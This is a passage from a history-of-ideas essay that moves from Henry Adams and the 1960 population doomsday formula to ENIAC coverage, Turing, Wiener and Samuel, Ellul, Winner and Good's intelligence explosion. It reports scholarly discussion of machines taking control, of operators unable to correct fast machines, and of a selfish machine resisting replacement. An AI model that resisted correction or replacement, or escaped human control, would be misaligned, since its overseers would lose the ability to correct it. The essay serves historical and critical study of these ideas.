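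The historian David Nye's *American Technological Sublime* uses Perry Miller's phrase for the awe and wonder, often mixed with terror, that people feel before great works of engineering. People feel much the same before waterfalls and canyons, so the feeling is poor evidence that a machine is superior to anybody. Langley saw the same dynamos as an ingenious way to carry off the heat of some coal burning in a dirty, hidden engine-house.

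Adams compared the dynamo with the Virgin Mary, whereas engine-builders had compared their machines with horses and men. He measured the dynamo and the Virgin by how strongly each drew people to act, and concluded that the dynamo was weaker: "All the steam in the world could not, like the Virgin, build Chartres."

Few people shared Adams's alarm. In *History, Science, and Metaphor*, Hatch looked through popular American magazines from 1893 and 1900 and found that most articles on electricity were complacent, with their writers expecting it to become a very good servant. Hatch also shows that Adams was looking for something like the dynamo before he found it. Adams had seen dynamos in Chicago in 1893, and in 1897 he was already trying to explain German politics by the physics of gases. In a letter of November 1900, he described sitting beside the machines for hours and asking them, "with infinite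 courtesy", where in Hell they were going.

One of Hatch's exceptions is the inventor Nikola Tesla, who published an article on human energy the same year. Tesla treated humanity as a moving mass whose energy was half the mass times the square of its velocity, though he admitted that nobody could yet compute the velocity. He thought good food, peace and work would increase this energy, whereas Adams used similar physics and expected disaster.

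### Coal and the new American

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a later chapter of the autobiography, Adams tried to measure the speed of history. He chose coal because people in the nineteenth century had agreed to measure their progress that way. He wrote that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

Adams's six doublings between 1840 and 1900 amount to a 64-fold increase in useful power. He reckoned that, with better engines, a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much useful power in 1900 as in 1840. By his figures, then, the tonnage of coal rose only 16 to 21 times, doubling about every fourteen or fifteen years.

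Adams's second example is weaker. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved this seven times and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he called accurate enough. But he had assumed the rule to get this figure, and he didn't check it against a real ship.

Growth with a constant doubling time is steady, so Adams's law of acceleration required slower doubling in earlier centuries. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and wrote that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". But the period does matter, because the acceleration consists entirely of the difference between those doubling times and ten years.

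Adams's superhuman being is a person. He predicted that by 2000 Americans would command limitless power, and that the new American would be "a sort of God" compared with any earlier creature. Yet he also wrote as though nobody controlled that power. He described forces that seized a man by the wrists and flung him about as if he had hold of a live wire, and a law of acceleration that would not relax "to suit the convenience of man". This is a very pure form of technological determinism, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people mined coal because they were paid to.

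### The square roots of history

Adams went further in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay he dated 1 January 1909. He proposed that human thought passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that each phase lasts the square root of the length of the one before.

| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
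| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

The last phase takes its name from the ether, the invisible substance that physicists then thought carried light. It would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Adams also considered letting the Mechanical Phase run for another century, to 2000. The next two phases would then last 20 years, the square root of 400, and about 4.5 years, the square root of 20, so the end would come in about 2025.

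The rule fails as physics because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. It is also 30 decades, whose square root is about five and a half decades, or 55 years. Adams got 17.5 years only because he counted in years, which are an arbitrary unit.

Adams stopped in 1921 because he had run out of phases, but his rule has no end point. After the phase of about four years, the next phases would last about 2 years, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1. Repeated square roots approach 1 and never go below it, so a new phase would begin every year or so forever.

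The physics Adams borrowed does not support his case either. The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had worked out how many conditions, such as temperature and pressure, can be changed independently while a substance stays in a given combination of phases. For ice, water and vapour together the number is zero, according to Chemistry Explained's *Josiah Willard Gibbs*, because all three are in equilibrium at only one temperature and one pressure. Gibbs's rule does not include time, and a block of ice can stay frozen for a million years if nobody warms it. Adams took his "law of squares" from electricity, where the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance between them. That relationship does not involve time either.

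Adams knew that his scheme was speculative and offered it "merely for the amusement of guessing". Readers disagree about how seriously he meant it. Hatch thinks that Adams still believed history followed mechanical laws. Burich (1991), in *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis*, thinks that Adams used the new physics to show that history has breaks no law can predict. Burich's best evidence dates from 1900. Adams had calculated that history changed course every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and then decided that the next term in the series was "not 1920, but infinity". The dates in the 1909 essay fit Hatch's reading better, since Adams would have had little reason to work out the future to the year if he thought it was unpredictable.

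### Two kinds of growth

A quantity *x* grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx

This gives *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. If *k* is 7% a year, *x* doubles about every ten years, as Adams thought coal power did, but never becomes infinite.

Growth is hyperbolic when each unit also grows faster the more units there are. In the simplest case, growth is proportional to the square of the size:

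dx/dt = kx²

The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where *T* is a fixed date that depends on *k* and the starting size. As *t* approaches *T*, the denominator approaches zero and *x* grows without limit, with each doubling taking half the time left before *T*.

The exponent need not be exactly 2, because any power of *x* above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Fitting a hyperbolic curve to data is exciting because it gives that date. But the curve must eventually stop describing any real quantity, since nothing made of matter becomes infinite.

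### Friday the thirteenth

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula for the world's population in *Science*. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills and then level off. But people can talk to each other, and the engineers suggested that a larger population makes a more effective coalition against nature, so its members live better and multiply faster. Condorcet had expected something similar from a larger and better-educated public.

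They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola above. The typical error was about 7%, which is small for two thousand years of very rough estimates. The population would become infinite at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the date would be von Foerster's 115th birthday, so naming a day was presumably a joke.

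The paper was part satire and part campaign. The engineers agreed with optimists that technology would keep everyone fed, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." The engineers wanted governments to hold the population steady, which meant cutting the average family to little more than two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* introduced von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". But he and his colleagues had only described what would happen if the population kept growing as it had.

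For decades the world's population grew even faster than the formula required. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the question for many years, published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The comparison below shows the formula's results and United Nations estimates, in billions.

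| Mid-year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

When 13 November 2026 came, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

Population growth fell below the rate the formula required long before the total population fell below the formula's prediction. World population was growing at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, faster than at any time before or since, and the rate has now fallen to under 1%. The formula required the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% in 1960 to nearly 4% in 2000 and about 15% in 2020. The real rate had dropped below the required one by the mid-1970s, but the population was then so far above the predicted total that the prediction took another twenty years to overtake it. Anyone who compared only totals in 1975, or even in 1990, would therefore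 have thought the prediction was holding up well, although the accelerating growth it depended on had ended.

This also explains why people date the end of the trend so differently. The title of an essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) dates it to 1960, close to when the growth rate stopped rising, while *End of the world in 2026?* dates it to around 2000, when the totals had visibly diverged.

Neither food nor space ran out. Parents had fewer children as more of their children survived, more girls went to school and contraception spread. Some governments, most harshly China's, also limited births. The formula depended on better technology leading to more people, as it had for most of history. In the twentieth century, better technology increasingly led to richer, smaller families instead. Twenty-four estimates of past population could not have shown this change, because it had hardly begun.

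A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the future unless whatever produced the curve continues. It may not even show which curve is right. *End of the world in 2026?* comes with an interactive version of the formula, and a reader who moves doomsday to about 2100 and adjusts the exponent still gets a reasonable match. The engineers themselves found that the formula, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They treated this as a joke, but it was also a reason to doubt the formula's predictions about the future. Ray Kurzweil's later curves of technological progress raise the same difficulty.

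### "Some essential singularity"

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design early electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that this progress appears to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

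Later writers often print Ulam's wording as von Neumann's own. Prasad reports that von Neumann "was quoted as claiming" that technological progress was approaching a mathematical singularity. But Ulam used no quotation marks, gave no date for the conversation, and did not say which of them had thought of the word "singularity". In December 1957 he wrote to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written his draft in haste and had not yet corrected it, so he may have chosen the phrasing hurriedly to meet a deadline.

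The claim is cautious. Ulam writes that progress gives the *appearance* of approaching a singularity, as the population curve did in 1960, and he offers no formula or date. Human affairs "as we know them" could also end without humanity ending, just as farming and steam power had each ended an older way of life.

"Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics, and both men knew it. The hyperbola has a simpler kind of singularity, where the curve goes to infinity. Near an essential singularity a function varies much more wildly. In any region around the point, however small, it comes as close as you like to every possible value. If they meant the term strictly, the comparison suggests a future that nobody can calculate, more than one in which something becomes infinite. But they were friends talking, and may have used "essential" only for emphasis.

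Ulam's conversation with von Neumann was about technical change in general and what it does to human life, and Ulam mentions no thinking machine. Elsewhere in the memoir he describes von Neumann's work on computers and on the theory of machines that reproduce, but he does not connect it with this conversation. Just before reporting the conversation, he recalls von Neumann's fear that people might stop valuing abstract science. Vernor Vinge later gave the word "singularity" its now familiar link with machines more intelligent than people.

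## Electronic brains and fears of lost control, 1945 to 1977

Ulam was writing for mathematicians, but newspaper readers had been hearing about thinking machines since mid-February 1946, when the US Army announced ENIAC. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had built the electronic calculator for the Army at the University of Pennsylvania. An Associated Press story, reprinted in *ENIAC 75* (2021), called it a "30-ton monster" that combined electronics with the abacus.

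### A thirty-ton brain

Reporters watched Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, push a button to make ENIAC add 5,000 numbers. It finished in a second, before they looked up. Burks then had it calculate the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target, and ENIAC finished in 20. The same calculation took a person three days, so ENIAC was about 4,300 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But the Philadelphia Record credited it with the work of 20,000 people, and several papers reported that it had done 100 years of mathematics in two hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, matching that speed would take 100,000 people.

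As with steam engines and horses, the number depended on which job the writer chose. The two hours also excluded the time people spent preparing the machine. A group of women programmed it, partly by arranging cables and switches, and according to *ENIAC 75*, a complex problem took weeks to enter and correct.

The computer scientist C. Dianne Martin studied press coverage of ENIAC in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993), and adapted part of that work in *ENIAC* (1995) for the machine's fiftieth anniversary. She used 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, which were among the documents in a lawsuit between two computer companies. She looked mainly at the headlines, noting the nouns, adjectives and actions they applied to the machine. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence,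 infallibility and consciousness. One Philadelphia paper announced that the new electronic brain "Thinks Faster than Einstein", and the New York Post joked that ENIAC wouldn't look after the baby yet.

Of the 36 headlines Martin prints as examples, only nine call the machine a brain, some in quotation marks. Another, from The Baltimore Sun, calls it the "Brain Child" of a Johns Hopkins man, meaning that he thought of it. The New York Times wrote of a computer and The Washington Post of a calculator. These examples are not a random sample, but they suggest that many editors did not call the machines brains.

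Martin argues that the coverage shaped public attitudes for decades. She cites surveys from 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 in which a significant number of people saw computers as "awesome thinking machines" and agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what they could do. The surveys show that the belief lasted, but they are weak evidence that newspapers caused it. The earliest came seventeen years after the headlines, by which time people had also encountered computers in films and at work.

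ENIAC's makers were more careful. The War Department cautioned that the machine did not replace creative thinking. Mauchly told an algebra student that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, so bigger machines would increase the country's need for trained mathematicians. But the engineers also wanted public money for their next computer, and Martin thinks a dramatic press conference was one way to get it.

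### Whether to call it a brain

The Times of London ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain" on 1 November 1946. Its source was more likely a speech by Lord Mountbatten than the *Nature* piece on ENIAC by the physicist Douglas Hartree, to which Martin traces it. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), published in the Press, the Christchurch newspaper that had once printed Butler's letter, reports that Mountbatten told radio engineers about machines that could exercise choice and judgment and even play chess. He called this a "revolution of the mind".

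Hartree objected within a week. In a letter to The Times, which *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes, he wrote that the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In 1949 he supported his argument with Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. He seems to have been the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work.

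In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, a study of BBC radio talks, Jones (2016) quotes Hartree as granting the machines "a limited amount of judgement", because they could test a result and use it to choose the next step. Hartree still refused to call them "brains", since a person had to work out every possible course beforehand.

Edmund Berkeley, an American actuary who had worked with early computers, defended calling them brains in *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), one of the first popular books about computers. He judged thinking by what it accomplished, and since the new machines could "calculate, conclude, and choose", he thought it fair to say that they think. In his view, they did with metal and wire what a brain does with nerves, and they had a giant's powers.

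Berkeley's claims were more modest than his title. He wrote that the machines could not make bright guesses, decide all their own instructions or make sense of a complicated situation around them, all of which a fox can do. To show readers how a mechanical brain works, he described a tiny machine called Simon, which could handle only the numbers 0 to 3. Simon thinks if thinking means handling information by rules, but few people who read the title can have imagined a machine so simple.

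People who objected to calling computers "brains" usually explained how simple a computer's parts were. The physicist Donald MacKay did this on the BBC in 1950, explaining binary numbers and storage. Jones points out that nobody knew how brains worked, so nobody could say whether a similar explanation of the brain's smallest parts would make human thought look just as unlikely. The zoologist J. Z. Young warned his own listeners that year not to expect to understand a body by dividing it into ever smaller pieces. He emphasised how the pieces were organised. McDermott later made much the same point about Deep Blue.

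Business-machine companies had a commercial reason to stop people from calling computers "electronic brains." Penn State describes research by Yood on cartoons inspired by the term. In one, an angry boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. The industry ran a publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy their jobs.

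### Turing's answer to Lovelace

In 1946 Alan Turing, who was designing a computer for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, sounded like one of the cautious engineers. He told a newspaper that the fashion for decrying human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". By 1950 he was arguing that machines might think.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", published that year in the philosophical journal *Mind*, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game sets a very broad standard of comparison, since people can talk about anything. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that critics pushed Turing to adopt this standard. He had been content with chess until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist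 and philosopher Michael Polanyi demanded a mastery of human language.

Turing named one objection after Lovelace, though he was also answering Hartree. He thought the machine she knew had given her no reason to expect more. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything new by saying that a person's original work may also grow out of teaching. When people said that a machine can never surprise us, he replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people who made this objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

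Turing's more constructive answer was to build a machine with something like a child's mind and teach it, partly by rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he granted that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but saw no need to suppose that "we know what we are doing" when we give the orders. A programmer may therefore write every instruction without being able to predict the result.

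### Turing's machines take control

In the same talk, Turing considered what would follow if machines could think, in a passage that *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes at length. Even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

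Turing went further in another talk from about that year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Eventually, he said, we should expect machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. I. J. Good, his wartime colleague, later suggested that machines would improve by designing their successors.

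Gonçalves reads these passages as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at intellectuals who looked down on mechanical work and would one day find machines doing their own. This reading fits the second talk well, since Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, then assured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But Turing could mock intellectuals and still believe the forecast, and Gonçalves thinks he did believe such machines were possible.

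Turing borrowed his ending from Butler, who had called the same idea obviously absurd. Neither Butler, in his letter, nor Turing explained why a machine that thinks better than people would stop doing as they ask. Norbert Wiener described how people could lose control even of a machine that does exactly what they ask.

### Wiener in Science

Wiener, an American mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1951 he told BBC listeners that a computer might soon cost about as much as a single labourer, and that it was not socially safe for a few people to make a quick fortune from factories whose former workers had no jobs. By the end of the decade he also worried about how the machines would behave.

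Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*, rejected the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. He also rejected the inference that people could therefore always step in and change what a machine was doing. His best evidence against the belief was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

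Wiener argued against the inference on the grounds that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but the machine may finish its task long before they do. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes are perfect. The operator of a fast machine has a working switch but doesn't know that he should use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

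Wiener then considered what such a machine would be doing in the meantime. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum production, its owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory's machinery. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might likewise win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. Wiener concluded that people "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

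Wiener also drew a comparison with slavery. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen came nearer.

### Samuel's reply and his checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his argument that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from these by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

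According to *Arthur Samuel*, an article about Samuel's career, AI researchers like games because it is easy to compare a computer's results with a person's. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes his checkers program, which looked several moves ahead, assuming that each player would choose the best move available. It could rarely search to the end of the game, so it scored the positions it reached by adding up features such as mobility and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight.

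The program learned by rote and by generalisation. In rote learning, it stored positions with their scores, so that when one turned up again at the edge of its search, it could in effect look further ahead. In generalisation, it compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking ahead, and adjusted the weights when the two differed.

Samuel gave the program the rules of the game, a list of features and what he called a sense of direction, chiefly that it is good to have more pieces than your opponent. He did not specify how much weight each feature should have, or even whether it should count for or against a player. After eight or ten hours of machine play, the program played better than he did.

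Samuel's instructions led to every move the program made, but he had not put in the judgment that beat him, because he didn't have it. So "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the moves follow from the programmer's instructions, but not in the sense that the programmer knows what the moves will be. Turing had already made this distinction in 1951. Samuel needed the second sense to show that a programmer stays in control, and his own program is a counterexample to it.

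Samuel's reply works much better against the argument about slavery. A slave disobeys because he has wishes of his own, but the checkers program had none, and it became more skilful without becoming less obedient. Wiener had partly invited this reply by mixing two kinds of fable. The monkey's paw grants wishes without wanting anything, but Wiener also retold the story of a genie who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him.

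Saying that a machine has no will does not answer the example of the bottle factory, which goes wrong because it follows its instructions. Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions even makes Wiener's worry easier to state. If the programmer asks for the wrong thing, every smaller aim the machine derives from that request will serve it too. A machine without a will can also be too fast for its operator.

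Wiener made too much of the checkers program. He wrote that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel lost games to the program and could no longer predict its moves, but he could still turn it off. To show that this unpredictability was dangerous, Wiener needed a case where the machine acted quickly and mistakes had serious consequences, and in 1960 he had to imagine one.

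Beating Samuel was also a modest standard. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement that never lived up to its publicity. People wrongly concluded that computers had mastered checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against two of the world's best players.

Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. This had little force for anyone who accepted part of the second option. Turing, for example, thought that brains obey physical laws like everything else.

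Newspapers readily publicized Wiener's warning. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". In *Fortune*, *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (Burck, 1964) gave business readers Samuel's side, assuring them that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and its program, though the same is true of the bottle factory.

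Samuel (1981) was no less critical of Wiener in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani. He accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and said that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for man's failings. Yet he agreed with a 1952 article in which Wiener had written that the machine's dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a fair description of the bottle factory. By 1981 the two men's views differed mainly on whether to call a human mistake dangerous when a machine carries it out faster than anyone can correct it.

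### Ashamed of one's hands

Other critics thought people had already lost control to things that nobody would call intelligent. The philosopher Günther Anders had fled Nazi Germany and spent years in exile in the United States. He began *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) with his 1942 diary, in which he described visiting an exhibition of machinery in California with a friend. The friend lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, and Anders concluded that he was ashamed of how clumsy they looked beside the exhibits.

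Anders called this feeling "Promethean shame". He thought people feel it because they were born instead of made. A manufacturer can improve a product with each new model and replace a broken one with an identical copy, but nobody can do either for a person. Machines are superior here only by the standards of manufacturing, and Anders complained that people had accepted those standards for themselves. Carlyle had made a similar complaint in 1829.

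Anders also told a story about the Korean War, in which American leaders took away General Douglas MacArthur's power to make a decision that might have started a world war, and gave it to an "electric brain". The story is doubtful, and it is better evidence of how ready people were to believe that a machine had decided than of what happened. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after an open quarrel about policy. Even if officials did consult a computer, they would have chosen the question and the data and decided whether to follow the answer.

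Anders is more convincing on what he called the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. The crew of one aircraft can kill a hundred thousand people with an atomic bomb, and nobody can picture or mourn that many. Wiener feared that we would understand our machines too late, and Anders thought we might never understand some of our products.

### Technique and the one best way

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, published *La Technique* in 1954, and it reached American readers ten years later as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient available, including filing systems and propaganda campaigns as well as machines such as turbines.

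Ellul argued that technique had become autonomous. He thought that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they no longer really choose between them, because whoever keeps the worse method will lose to a rival. Thousands of unknown people make small improvements, which combine to suggest further ones. The new methods also cause problems that only more technique can solve. For example, when cars cause traffic jams, cities hire traffic engineers. Ellul compared a person's role in this to "a slug inserted into a slot machine", which starts the operation without taking part in it.

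Much of this extends the professor's argument in *Erewhon* from machines to every kind of organisation. Its weak point is the idea of efficiency, because a method is efficient only for some purpose, and somebody loses by it. Mill owners and their spinners, for example, would have used very different measures to judge the self-acting mule. Someone has to decide what to measure before anybody can find the one best way, so people still make the choice that Ellul thought had vanished, but they make it earlier. People who choose a different measure can still lose out to competitors, and Ellul's argument is strongest where they do.

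Ellul denied being a fatalist. In his foreword to the American edition, he wrote that he was describing what would happen if people failed to assert themselves, but the book gives them little idea how to do so.

### Winner on dependence

In the magazine Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), 92% of the adults surveyed agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, and more than a third thought that computers dehumanised society to some extent. People could give those answers without believing in an awesome thinking machine, because a computer that prints everybody's bills is also hard to escape.

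Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) explained how people could lose control to such machines. Winner collected many statements that technology was running out of control and traced them to people's experience of depending on large technical systems and the institutions that run them. An electricity network, for example, needs fuel, trained staff, land for its lines and laws to protect it. Once a city relies on the network, those needs come before people's other wishes, because a failure would hurt everyone.

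Winner called one result "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. The organisation that runs a system may influence the officials meant to regulate it, or encourage the demand it claims to serve. A space agency that has reached the Moon still has its rockets and engineers, so it looks for another mission. People make the decisions at each stage, but hardly anyone can decide against the system as a whole. Unlike Wiener's operator, who doesn't know when to use the switch, the operator in Winner's account may know but not dare to use it.

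This account improves on Ellul's because it identifies organisations that a government could in principle break up or regulate. It also changed how Winner read *Frankenstein*. He thought Victor Frankenstein's great failure was abandoning his creature without helping it find a place in the world, as engineers and politicians do when they release a technology and ignore what it will require of people.

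Winner suggested as a remedy that groups disconnect some of their technical systems for a time, to discover how far they depended on them and what they could do without. He called this "epistemological Luddism". It is milder than the Erewhonians' destruction of their machines, though it would still endanger anyone whose life depended on one of the systems.

### The people who chose

Historians and sociologists who favour social shaping answered that talk of autonomous technology hides the people who chose it. Jones draws on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who argued in 1984 that different groups see different things in a new technology. In their best-known case, the bicycle, athletic young men liked the high-wheeler because it was fast and risky, while many women and older riders saw a machine that threw people over the handlebars, so the low "safety" bicycle was not inevitable. Jones finds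 a similar split among speakers on the BBC. Most of the mathematicians and physicists saw the new computers as calculators, while those with a background in biology tended to see them as models of the brain.

ENIAC's history supports the view that technology does not develop by its own logic alone. Eckert said that all its components had been available ten or even fifteen years earlier, and he wondered why nobody had built it sooner. Leading designers of calculating machines at MIT, Harvard and Bell Labs thought the project foolish. The Army paid for it during the war because it needed firing tables for its guns.

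After the Second World War, American engineers had two promising designs for machine tools that would cut metal automatically. With "record-playback", a skilled machinist made one part while the tool recorded his movements on tape, and the tool then repeated them. With "numerical control", engineers worked out the instructions from a drawing. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that numerical control won largely because the US Air Force paid for it and because managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists, a motive Andrew Ure had also described. But numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to shape by hand, so managers had an engineering reason to choose it as well.

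These cases show that people choose technologies, often for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. They show less about what happens after the choice, which was Winner's main subject. The historian Thomas Hughes had described this in 1969, using the German chemical industry as his example. Before the First World War, one company learned to make ammonia under very high pressure. That left it with expensive plant and many specialists, who looked for other uses for their skills and settled on making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s ordinary petrol was much cheaper than petrol made from coal, but the company, by then part of the IG Farben combine, had already spent a fortune on the process. In December 1933 it accepted a guaranteed price for its petrol from the Nazi government. Hughes called this "technological momentum". The directors could have closed the plant, but twenty years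 of choices had given them strong reasons to keep it open.

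## From the ultraintelligent machine to the singularity, 1965 to 1993

Wiener, Ellul and Winner worried mostly about machines and systems that people already used, but the statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that nobody knew how to build. He had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later studied the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, for IBM.

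Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. People now remember the paper for a single paragraph, but in it Good set out to explain how groups of neurons work together, because he expected the machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits.

### The intelligence explosion

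Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

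Good compares the machine with one very clever person, but large teams design computers. A machine might be a better designer than any single engineer and still be worse than the combined thousands whose work went into it. It could not then improve on its own design, at least until its owners could afford to run many copies.

Good expected the jump past human ability to be cheap, though he had no evidence for the prices he suggested. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He had already made a similar guess in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent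 intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with the baby Newton's would cost only a little more than that.

For a self-improving machine to cause an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to make the next one at least as easy. Good did not say why this should be so. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated this premise explicitly and called it the proportionality thesis.

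Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of intelligence, and each later gain is *k* times the previous one. The table gives the total gain in points.

| Feedback factor *k* | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 99 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 11,639 |

When *k* is 0.9, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 100 points in total, while at 1.1 the total has no limit. Yet after three generations the two totals differ by only 6 points, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the first few machines.

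The speed of an explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction needed a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had reached the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, a machine that can rewrite its own program could improve much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

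Nobody knows what *k* would be for machine intelligence. A sceptic can point out that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step forward, and that researchers make the easy discoveries first. But Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the step before. That is indirect evidence at best, because no brain has yet redesigned itself and the comparison concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains.

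Good had thought about some of these difficulties. In his 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. He suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as some businesses are. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead.

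### Docile enough

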